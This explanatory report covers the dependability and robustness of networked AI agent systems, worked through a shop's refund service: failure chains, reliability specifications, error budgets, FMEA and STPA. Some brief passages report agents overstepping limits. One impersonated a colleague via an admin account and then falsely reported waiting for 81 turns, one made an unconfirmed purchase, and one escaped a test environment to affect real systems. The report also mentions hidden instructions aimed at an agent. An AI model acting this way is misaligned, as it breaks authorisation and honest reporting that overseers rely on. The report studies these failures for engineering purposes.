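# Robustness and dependability of networked AI systems: specification, testing and engineering

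## Dependability, robustness and security in networked AI systems

Dependability is the ability of a system to deliver a service that people have good reason to trust. The concept comes from fault-tolerant computing and generalises several older concepts, including availability, reliability and safety. Robustness is narrower. It is the ability of a system to keep working acceptably when its inputs, tools or surroundings are abnormal.

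A networked AI system is a service in which AI models, tool servers, data stores, other agents and human overseers communicate over networks. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent. A tool server offers agents functions such as database queries or payments, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for such calls. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, stress that a deployed AI system includes data, software, tools, memory, human oversight and the interactions among them, as well as a model. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and takes the wrong action. No component appears to have failed when examined in isolation.

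### A refund service and what it depends on

An online shop might use AI agents to handle refunds automatically. A customer writes that a coat arrived with a torn sleeve and asks for a refund. A controller agent reads the request and assigns the work. A records agent fetches the order through a tool server, and a policy agent uses the order and the shop's rules to decide whether to refund and how much. A verifier agent checks that the evidence supports the decision. A payment call then sends the money. The agents have different instructions and tool permissions, but they all use one hosted model, which the shop rents from a provider.

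A diagram of those steps would leave out most of what the service needs in order to run:

- the model endpoint, which is the network address where the agents send text and receive the model's answers
- the serving cluster, the provider's machines that run the model behind that endpoint
- the cloud, which supplies the shop (and perhaps the provider too) with computing, storage and networking
- the identity service, which establishes who the customer is and which agent may call which tool
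- the tool servers for orders and payments, with the databases behind them
- memory, meaning the notes and case histories that agents keep from one step or one contact to the next
- the human reviewers who take the cases that the agents pass on

Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard vocabulary for such relations in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They define system A's dependence on system B as the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. This ranges from complete independence to the case where any failure of B makes A fail. They define trust as accepted dependence, though the acceptance may be unthinking, and suggest judging its extent by which of B's failures A cannot tolerate. For example, a shop with no plan for an outage of its identity service trusts that service completely, even if nobody decided that it should.

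The software around the model can also cause failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the program that builds the model's context, calls the tools, tracks state and schedules checks. They scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had produced.

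### The attributes of dependability

Avižienis and colleagues split dependability into five attributes. Security, in their scheme, combines two of the five with confidentiality.

| Attribute | Meaning | A breach in the refund service | Belongs to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Availability | Readiness for correct service | The model endpoint is down and customers get no decision | Dependability and security |
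| Reliability | Continuity of correct service | The service answers every request but gets some decisions wrong | Dependability |
| Safety | Absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings | A runaway loop of payment calls empties the shop's account | Dependability |
| Integrity | Absence of improper alterations to the system | A stray write changes the stored refund rules | Dependability and security |
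| Maintainability | Ability to undergo modification and repair | Nobody can correct a rule without closing the service for a day | Dependability |
| Confidentiality | Absence of unauthorised disclosure | A reply to one customer contains another's address | Security |

The attributes can conflict. A refund service that stops whenever a request is in doubt will rarely pay out money wrongly, but it will also leave many customers waiting. Wang and colleagues therefore want each attribute to be measured separately.

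Papers on AI agents often use "reliability" to mean dependability as a whole. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It therefore treats safety as part of reliability, whereas the older scheme treats them as separate attributes of dependability.

The 2004 taxonomy's second definition of dependability is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Every real system sometimes fails, and this definition gives a criterion for deciding when a system is no longer dependable. To apply it, someone has to state how frequent and how severe failures may be, usually as a numerical target.

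### From fault to failure

The terms "fault", "error" and "failure" have distinct meanings in this field, although people use them almost interchangeably in ordinary speech. A fault causes an error, which is a wrong internal state. A failure is the wrong service that users receive.

Suppose a maintainer updates the shop's order database, and the tool server then starts returning an item's list price in the field where it used to return the price paid. This fault lies dormant for orders at full price, because the two figures are the same. Then a customer returns a coat with a list price of €80 that she bought for €60 in a sale. The records agent receives €80 and writes it into the case file as the amount paid. The case file now contains an error, but nobody outside the system has noticed it. The policy agent applies the refund rule correctly to the wrong figure, and the verifier finds that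 the decision agrees with the case file. The payment call then sends the customer €80, which is €20 too much. The service has now failed, because the error has reached the customer.

No alarm goes off at any point. A failure of this sort, where the system appears healthy while its result is wrong, is a silent failure. (In the 2004 taxonomy that phrase means a service that delivers nothing at all, and the term for a failure without a warning is "unsignaled failure".)

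Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never have an effect outside the system. The service may not need the incorrect part of the state, something may overwrite it, or redundancy may catch it. A verifier that compared the refund with the card receipt would have caught the error in this example.

Whether an event is a fault or a failure depends on which component is being considered. The tool server has already failed when it returns €80, because it has delivered wrong service to its user, the records agent. For the records agent, that failure is an external fault, which originates outside its boundary and enters through its interface. One component's failure is therefore the next component's fault, and the chain can continue through every component in the system. The taxonomy uses the same idea when it defines robustness as "dependability with respect to external faults".

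Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, apply this scheme to tool servers. They divide a server's failures into timing failures, where the response comes late or never, and content failures, where it arrives but is wrong or unusable. To see which occur in practice, they mined discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP server repositories. Of the 14,829 failures their classifier identified, 10,393 were explicit error messages, which at least alert the client to a problem. Another 2,725 were outputs that were slightly wrong, plainly wrong or of the wrong type. The true share of such outputs is probably higher, since people report only the failures they notice.

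How far an error spreads through a multi-agent system depends on whether later agents check it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a human colleague might check a dubious result, whereas an agent built on a language model typically accepts it as a premise for its own work, so a small early error grows at each step. Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median position of the original fault was 18% of the way into the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These percentages are approximate because a single language model instance annotated each run. The sample also excludes runs where an agent noticed a mistake and corrected it, since it includes only failures. An experiment reported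 in *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) is also consistent with the argument: of 15,882 communication faults deliberately introduced into multi-agent systems, 80.2% ended in task failure.

Wang and colleagues analyse one run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing done and the account still under the wrong name.

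The classical concepts also fit language-model agents poorly in three ways, according to the same paper, and all three problems can arise in the refund service. First, conventional software attaches a key to a payment request so that the payment service recognises a repeat and does not pay twice. An agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so a key derived from the first version may not match one derived from the second. Second, an integrity check can confirm that the case file still reads €80, as the records agent wrote it, even though the figure is wrong. Third, some effects lie outside the system's control, so restoring the agents to an earlier state does not recover money already paid.

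### Dependability as a security principle

One reason to treat dependability as part of security is that availability and integrity appear in both lists in the table. Another is that an attack follows the same chain of events as an accident. Avižienis and colleagues define an attack as a malicious external fault, and a vulnerability as an internal fault that allows an external one, malicious or not, to cause harm. They compare an intrusion to a physical disturbance that enters a device because the device lacks shielding.

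The list-price fault is a vulnerability in this sense. The customer with the torn sleeve triggers it innocently, but a dishonest customer who notices the extra €20 can keep buying and returning sale coats for as long as the shop sells them. Fifty returns cost the shop €1,000. The service goes through the same steps in both cases, and one repair to the tool server stops both.

Researchers in two fields came to this view. Dependability researchers recognised that non-malicious faults were only part of the problem, and security researchers, who had long concentrated on confidentiality, saw that integrity and availability needed more attention. Ross Anderson starts from the merged view in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the first chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, where he describes the field as building systems "to remain dependable in the face of malice, error, or mischance".

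Governments have adopted similar language. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, agreed a set of AI principles in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and revised them in 2024. Under Principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", so that in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" they "function appropriately" without "unreasonable safety and/or security risks". A second clause calls for mechanisms, as appropriate, that let people safely override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. A third concerns the integrity of information. The Recommendation is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

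In its commentary in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the OECD includes withstanding digital security risks in robustness, which is much broader than what most measurements of robustness cover. Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability under natural variation and incidental faults but do not evaluate adversarial attacks. Iannillo and colleagues inject only everyday production problems and exclude intelligent attackers. These are reasonable choices for an experiment, but a good score in either study gives no evidence of how a system would handle the misuse that principle 1.4 mentions.

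### Ordinary requests and chosen ones

The gap arises partly because the failure rate depends on which requests the service receives. Suppose that 2% of ordinary refund requests concern discounted orders, and that the service overpays on all of these and no others. Its failure rate is then 2% on ordinary traffic, but 100% for a customer who deliberately returns only discounted goods.

More generally, let p(x) be the share of ordinary requests that are of kind x. The full set of these shares is the service's operational profile, which records how often each kind of request and condition occurs in real use. Let f(x) be the probability that the service fails on a request of kind x. The failure rate on ordinary traffic is then

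F = Σ p(x) · f(x)

An attacker looks for the kind of request where f(x) is largest. Since no single term p(x)f(x) can exceed the sum F, we can conclude from F only that f(x) ≤ F / p(x). If F is 2%, a kind that makes up half of the traffic can fail at most 4% of the time, but for a kind that makes up 2% of the traffic or less, the bound is 100% or more and so rules nothing out. A request that no ordinary customer would send, such as a photograph of a torn sleeve with hidden instructions to the policy agent, is not included in the sum. Testing on more ordinary requests makes F more precise but does not show how often the system fails on a request like this.

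Work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as an image, established a version of this point a decade ago. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compares the smallest change to an input that flips its label with the amount of random noise the classifier tolerates. The noise tolerance gives only an upper bound on the smallest change, so a classifier can tolerate a lot of noise and still mislabel an input after a tiny, deliberately chosen change. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, reported that this was true of the best classifiers of the time. They also analysed a middle regime, partly random and partly worst-case, with bounds that run continuously between the two extremes. Many real attackers fall in this middle regime. A customer of the refund service, for example, controls the wording of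 the request and the photograph but not the order database. The theorems are about classifiers, however, and should not be used to derive numbers for an agent system.

Byzantine fault tolerance, the strongest kind of fault tolerance, keeps a system's output correct even when some components behave arbitrarily, including maliciously. Schneider (2007), in *Schneider on Security*, argues that it is an oversimplification to say this closes the gap between fault tolerance and security. Such methods are designed almost exclusively for correct and timely output, and typically don't address confidentiality or the evidence that would convince a third party where an output came from. For example, a refund service could pay the right amount every time and still leak its customers' addresses.

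Dependability engineering provides ways to prevent, tolerate, remove and forecast faults, and estimates their frequency and severity under stated conditions. A dependability engineer dealing with the list-price fault would ask how many orders are discounted and how much the overpayments total, and would add a check of refunds against receipts. Security engineering begins by identifying who can choose the input, what they can reach and what they stand to gain. A security engineer would ask who could find out about the fault and how often one account could exploit it before anyone noticed. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a specification has to name the classes of fault and the environment of use to which its requirements apply. It can legitimately exclude attackers, as long as the exclusion is written down and someone else is responsible for dealing with them.

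## Specifying what counts as failure and how much is tolerable

A reliability requirement is useful only if someone can test it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reliability as the extent to which an AI system "functions as intended by the developer or user". This is reasonable for everyday use, but a tester could not apply it to the refund service, because the shop intends to pay only what its rules allow, while a customer may intend to get the whole price back. The definition also doesn't specify a time period, conditions of use or a tolerable number of failures.

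### The three parts of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it has a failure definition, an operational envelope and evidence. The failure definition lists the events that count as failures. The operational envelope is the range of users, inputs, tools and conditions to which the claim applies, including any expected drift and adversarial conditions. The evidence comes from tests before release, and from monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

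The claim "The refund service is 99% accurate" includes none of the three. A testable version might be "In June, an audit of 3,000 randomly chosen requests from identified customers, for orders of up to €500, found 21 wrong decisions or payments (0.7%). The model, prompts and refund rules stayed the same throughout."

The last clause of that claim matters because evidence applies only to the configuration that produced it. When anyone changes a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, Pan and colleagues expect the team to document the change and retest whatever it affects. This is difficult for a shop that rents its model, because the provider may update it even if the shop changes nothing. The specification should therefore name the model version.

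The same paper specifies the three parts for self-driving cars tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A failure was a disengagement, meaning an exit from autonomous mode, and the evidence was the companies' records of events and mileage. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements and Zoox 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many per 1,000 miles (0.593 against Waymo's 0.083). A limit on the total number of failures would therefore have wrongly favored Zoox. The definition of failure also excludes cases where a car behaves dangerously but nobody takes over.

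### Sorting the outcomes

For the refund service, it helps to put every request into one of five classes.

| Outcome | What happens in the refund service |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | The service makes the right decision and pays the right sum, using only permitted steps |
| Safely declined or escalated | The service declines to decide, pays nothing, and passes the case and its evidence to a reviewer |
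| Visibly failed | The customer gets an error message, or no answer within ten minutes |
| Silently wrong | The customer gets a normal-looking answer with the wrong decision or sum |
| Harmful | The service breaks a limit that no refund could justify, for example by disclosing another customer's address |

"Declined" here means that the service declines to decide. Telling a customer that she has no right to a refund is a decision, and it may be wrong. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which an airline's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. That error belongs in the "silently wrong" class because nothing in the answer warns the customer.

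If a request fits several classes, the most serious one should count. The final result alone isn't enough to determine the class, because a failure definition also has to cover unacceptable processes such as unauthorised actions and privacy breaches. Suppose the records agent opens three strangers' files before it finds the right order, and the shop then pays the right sum. The outcome is harmful even though the customer is content. Rabanser and colleagues mention a similar problem with OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Such an unauthorised purchase is a failure even if the user wanted the item.

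Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure. They have good reason to, because an agent that relies on list prices gets every full-price order right and then overpays on the first discounted one. But the requirement is hard to test. They warn that a model may write its reasoning afterwards to justify its answer, so a tester cannot treat that reasoning as a record of how the model reached the answer. A requirement about recorded actions is easier to check. For example, the shop could require the log of every payment to include a prior comparison of the sum with the card receipt.

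### Why safe refusal needs its own limit

Pan and colleagues consider a system to have behaved reliably if it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or asks a human. This makes sense for refunds, because a short delay usually does less harm than a wrong payment. But if the specification doesn't penalise hand-offs, the service can meet any accuracy target by handing off every case.

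Suppose the shop receives 30,000 requests in 30 days and allows wrong outcomes on 1% of them, which is 300. If the service decides 25,500 requests itself and hands off 4,500, those 300 errors are 1.2% of its own decisions. If it hands off 27,000, it can still make 300 errors and meet the 1% limit, but those errors are 10% of the 3,000 decisions it makes.

Reviewers also have limited time. Handing off 4,500 cases over 30 days means 150 a day. At six minutes each, that is 15 hours of work, or about a full day for two people. Handing off 27,000 would take 90 hours a day. Reviewers under that pressure are likely to approve cases without reading them, which would make the hand-off unsafe.

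A hand-off can also come too late, for example when a case reaches a reviewer after the payment has gone out. Pan and colleagues list late escalation as a separate failure. The specification should therefore limit the share of cases handed off and the time a case waits for a person. Exceeding the limit should prompt the team to investigate why so many cases are unclear. The specification should not force the service to decide once it reaches the limit, because that would encourage guessing when the service is unsure.

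### Service-level objectives and error budgets

A service-level objective is a numerical target for a measured property of a service over a stated period. The error budget is the amount of failure the objective allows in that period. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, an objective of 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. An objective of 99% allows 7.2 hours, and 99.99% allows about 4.3 minutes.

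Minutes of downtime are an imperfect measure of what customers experience. At the shop's average rate of 1,000 requests a day, an outage of 43.2 minutes affects 30 requests. At five times that rate, perhaps on the Monday after a sale, it affects 150. This is a reason to set one objective for downtime and another for the share of requests that fail.

Teams use error budgets to decide when to release changes. While some budget remains, they can release new features and accept the risk of breaking something. Once it runs out, they stop releasing and work on repairs. The budget for wrong payments works the same way. If the shop tolerates wrong payments on 0.1% of requests, its budget is 30 wrong payments in 30 days. The list-price fault from the previous section affects the 2% of requests that concern discounted orders, or 20 a day, so it uses up the budget halfway through the second day.

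The team would know this only if it checked for wrong payments. An automatic probe can detect downtime within a minute, but the list-price fault is silent, so an unaudited service would appear to have its entire budget left. A correctness objective therefore needs to state how it will be measured, for example by a daily audit of randomly chosen requests against card receipts. If the audit covers 10% of requests and finds three wrong payments in the month, the best estimate is about 30 in total, which is enough to use up the budget.

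The budgets should also stay separate. A month without any downtime does not entitle the service to make more wrong payments.

### Risk, and failures that are rare but severe

The rate of failure says nothing about how bad the failures are. Pan and colleagues combine the two in a simple measure of risk:

R ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Risk is the probability that the system breaks one of its constraints multiplied by the expected severity when it does. Suppose that 0.1% of refund requests end in an overpayment averaging €20. The risk is 0.001 × €20 = €0.02 per request, or €600 over a month of 30,000 requests.

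Suppose instead that one request in a million sets off a runaway loop of payments that costs €20,000. The risk is again €0.02 per request. The shop would see the €600 loss every month and could plan for it. The loop, however, would occur about once in 33 months, so most months' records would show no sign of it, and a single occurrence might put a small shop out of business.

The safety score used by Rabanser and colleagues has the same limitation. It is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, with weights of 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent with low-severity violations on 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely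 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. They treat any deterioration in safety as violating a hard constraint.

Pan and colleagues add that severity in agent systems is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic. The average severity in a modest sample will then usually be too low, because the sample misses the catastrophic failures. A specification can address this by limiting the size of a loss as well as its frequency. The shop cannot easily show that a payment loop happens less than once in a million requests, but it can limit how much money leaves the account in an hour.

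### The refund service's specification

Some evidence supports setting a separate limit for payments. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and checked whether they made unauthorised changes, got amounts wrong, skipped identity checks or circumvented policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The test used only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the result is a reason for caution about payments, not an estimate of the shop's error rate.

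The shop's envelope covers identified customers, orders of up to €500, and up to 250 requests an hour. It also specifies the versions of the model, prompts, refund rules and tool servers. The targets below apply to a 30-day period, and the allowance is calculated for 30,000 requests.

| Property | Requirement | Allowance in 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong outcomes (silently wrong or harmful) | At most 1% of requests | 300 |
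| Wrong or duplicate payments, included in the line above | At most 0.1% of requests | 30 |
| Visible failures | At most 0.5% of requests | 150 |
| Hand-offs to reviewers | At most 15% of requests, each decided within one working day | 4,500 |
| Latency | A decision or hand-off within 30 seconds for 95% of requests and within 2 minutes for 99% | 1,500 slower than 30 seconds, of which 300 slower than 2 minutes |
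| Availability | 99.9% | 43.2 minutes of downtime |
| Time in degraded modes | At most 1% | 7.2 hours |
| Severe loss | No refund above the price paid, and automatic payments stop at €10,000 in any hour until a person restarts them | None |

Both error limits are shares of all requests. If only 18,000 of the 30,000 requests lead to a payment, 30 wrong payments are 0.1% of requests but 0.17% of payments, so a tester who divided by payments would report a breach when the system was within the limit.

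The limit on wrong payments also counts overpayments and underpayments together, although overpayments cost the shop money and underpayments cost its customers money. A service could stay within the limit even if all its errors were underpayments. The shop should report the two separately and may well want a stricter limit on underpayments.

A degraded mode is a planned, reduced way of working when a component is unavailable or untrusted. The shop permits three:

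- If the payment server is down, the service decides requests and queues the payments for up to 24 hours, and tells customers that the money will follow.
- If the model endpoint is down, the web form still accepts requests and sends them all to reviewers.
- If the order database is down or out of date, the service hands cases off and does not decide from the agents' memory.

Time in these modes counts as available if customers get an acknowledgement within two minutes. At the average rate, 7.2 hours without the model would add about 300 hand-offs, which the reviewers can handle. Under the specification, the service must not skip the verifier, pay without an order record, or switch to an untested model.

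The percentages describe ordinary traffic. As the previous section explained, they do not usefully limit failures when a customer deliberately chooses the requests that the service handles worst. For such customers the specification relies on caps. One account can receive at most €500 in 30 days before a person has to approve further refunds.

These targets would be too strict for some arrangements and too loose for others. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable as an autonomous system. If staff approved every refund before payment, the shop could tolerate more wrong proposals from the agents.

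### What law and standards require

The most direct legal requirement is in the European Union's AI Act. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backup and fail-safe plans are listed as one way to achieve robustness. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical level for any of these properties.

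The European Commission's *Article 9* comes closer to a testable requirement by obliging providers to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Providers must therefore choose thresholds in advance, but the law does not set their values. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

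These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A system already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

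The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15, but it provided that a high-risk system now counts as meeting the article's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the EU's regulation on products with digital elements. This does not apply to the article's accuracy or robustness requirements.

Article 15 probably doesn't bind the refund shop. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, and deciding whether to refund a torn coat resembles none of them. If the shop used the same agents to assess customers for credit, Article 15 could apply.

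The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. It divides risk management into four functions: Govern covers accountability and control of changes, Map covers the context of use, Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers mitigation and improvement. NIST has since issued an initial public draft of a method for designing evaluations. Pan and colleagues describe the method's four stages as stating the objectives, building evaluations for the context, applying the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence.

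The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint documents on the properties themselves. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a quality model for AI systems that includes robustness. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety, which concerns whether protective functions work when needed. These documents offer vocabulary and methods, but none of them specifies what share of the shop's refunds may be wrong. ISO and IEC revise their publications, so a specification that relies on one should cite the edition.

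Older safety fields set numerical limits on failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite a 10⁻⁵ limit on the probability of dangerous failure at SIL 4, the strictest level in the IEC's functional-safety standard, although the standard's actual band for protective functions that operate rarely is 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand. Such limits depend on agreement about what counts as a failure and on records of how much the systems were used. Pan and colleagues report that AI has no such agreement and that usage records are rarely available.

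### Specifications that a bad service can meet

A bad service can meet a specification that covers only uptime, since a server can answer every call and be wrong each time. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes separate evidence for different dimensions of reliability: uptime and recovery time for availability, outcome checks for correctness, latency percentiles for performance, and the age of the data for data quality. In the refund service, an order record that is six hours old may omit a more recent refund, in which case the service would pay the customer twice despite perfect uptime.

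Average accuracy is a better measure, but as Rabanser and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The shop could send the first agent's difficult cases to reviewers, but it couldn't do the same for the second, whose failures it can't predict. Accuracy also gives a badly formatted reply the same weight as a deleted file.

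Even a careful specification can fail if nobody checks that the service stays inside its envelope. Suppose the service gets 10% of sale orders wrong and 0.8% of other orders. When sale orders are 2% of requests, the overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.8% = 0.98%, which just meets the 1% limit. During the January sales, sale orders rise to 20% of requests, and the error rate rises to 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 0.8% = 2.64%. No component has changed, and the service would still pass the original test on the original mix of requests. The 1% claim holds only while sale orders make up less than about 2.2% of requests, so the envelope should include that figure, and someone at the shop has to count sale orders every day.

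## Finding the ways the system can fail

The specification lists the outcomes that count as failures. The next step, failure analysis, is to work out how the refund service could produce them, ideally before any occur. The analysis starts with a map of what depends on what and ends with a ranked list of failure modes, the specific ways a part of the system can go wrong.

### Mapping the dependencies

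The map is easiest to draw backwards from the payment, through the verifier's approval and the case file to the order tool server and its database. The map should also include people who take no part in a request but can change its result, such as the maintainer who updates the tool server.

Some weaknesses are already visible on the map. Losing the model endpoint stops every agent at once. Each agent between the order database and the payment works from what the previous one wrote. The card receipt is an independent record of the price paid, but no line connects it to the verifier.

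Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, recommend mapping dependencies across all the layers of an AI system, from hardware and power through software, models and data to the agents. They expect failures to spread upwards more often than downwards, because the upper layers cannot work without the lower ones. But an agent can also slow the database for everyone else by repeating a query thousands of times. They also want the teams responsible for different layers to share their assumptions. A database maintainer who doesn't know that an AI agent reads the delivery dates has no reason to warn anyone before changing the date format.

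### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team takes each component on the map and asks how it could go wrong. Each answer becomes a row with six entries. Suppose the order tool server has always returned delivery dates with the day first, and an update puts the month first:

- Component: the order tool server
- Failure mode: it returns dates in an unexpected format
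- Cause: a maintainer's update changed the format without notice
- Effect: the records agent reads a delivery on 4 March as 3 April. A customer who writes on 20 April appears to be 17 days past delivery when she is 47 days past it, and she gets a refund that the shop's 30-day rule doesn't allow
- Detection signal: some delivery dates lie in the future
- Control: the tool server declares its date format, and the harness rejects any response that doesn't match

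A conventional program that expected the day first would stop with an error at "03/25", since there is no 25th month. A language model may read it correctly as 25 March, so no error reveals that it is misreading other dates. It gets the date wrong whenever the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which happens on 132 days of the year.

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI systems by adding rows for handoffs, memory and agent behaviour. They also look for causes of failure in the surrounding organisation, such as unclear escalation paths and weak change control.

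The result of a failure mode and effects analysis depends on which failures the team thinks of. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* tested the method at a hospital trust, where two groups analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Neither group listed omitted doses, the most frequent failure in the trust's incident database. Their scores for severity and probability were much higher than those in the database and did not correlate significantly with them. Incident databases are incomplete, so the mismatch in scores may not be the groups' error, but missing the most commonly reported failure is harder to excuse.

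Working through one component at a time also makes it easy to overlook failures in which every component does its job.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses that gap by treating safety as a control problem. It is part of a framework that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Google has adopted the framework for its reliability engineering to focus on interactions between components. STPA has four steps, three of which *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) summarises from the STPA handbook. The analyst defines the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, draws the controllers with their control actions and feedback, and lists the unsafe control actions. Finally, the analyst builds loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen.

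Training slides from SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Under better conditions the state may not cause a loss, which gives the operators time to act. For the refund shop, one loss is paying out money it doesn't owe. A corresponding hazard is having two live payment requests for one refund.

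Unsafe control actions fall into four classes. Applied to the action "send payment", they look like this:

| Class | Unsafe control action in the refund service |
| --- | --- |
| Not given when needed | The service approves a refund but never sends the payment |
| Given when it is unsafe | The service sends a payment that has already gone through |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The service pays before the verifier has finished |
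| Stopped too soon or continued too long | After an outage, the service releases only half of its queued payments |

The last class is easy to forget. In an example from the STAMP Workshop (2026), an engineer stops the rollback of a faulty release before it is complete, so part of the live service keeps running the faulty version. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a more detailed checklist, in which an action may be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

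In one loss scenario for the second row, the payment server pays the customer, but its reply arrives after the time limit. The agent has no confirmation, so it tries again as designed, and the server pays again because the second request is also valid. A component-by-component FMEA would probably have listed "payment server is slow" with the effect "customer waits". *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues more generally that checking each component cannot replace checking the system.

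STPA has weaknesses of its own. It produces many scenarios but no frequencies, so it cannot show which scenarios deserve attention first. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* estimates that a system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. STPA also depends on the control diagram, so if the diagram omits the provider who updates the model, the analysis will omit the updates. And a scenario such as "the agent acts on a wrong delivery date" doesn't explain how the date could be wrong, which an FMEA of the tool server can help determine. For the refund service, it makes sense to use STPA on the few actions that can do real damage, such as payments and access to customer files, and to record the results as extra FMEA rows.

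Language models can draft parts of a hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found them effective at working systematically through its checklist. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), they speed up the writing of an FMEA but score severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently, so people have to check the scores. The drafting tool can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such a tool and identified hazards that included an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

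### Failure modes at four levels

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the operational loop in which an agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and its governance. A serious incident can involve all four. In the cyber evaluations they discuss, an agent found a network path out of its test environment (component), continued past the intended boundary (loop) and affected real systems without authorisation (conduct). The incident also exposed weak oversight of the test (governance).

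Stale retrieval, like the date-format fault, is a component failure. Suppose the shop extends its return period from 14 days to 30 and adds the new rule to a searchable index without deleting the old one. Such searches often rank passages by how closely they match the request, regardless of date, so the old rule may rank first. The policy agent then refuses a customer's return on day 20 and quotes a genuine shop document. If the verifier searches the same index, it may find the same passage and approve the refusal. Agents' stored notes cause the same problem if they have no expiry date.

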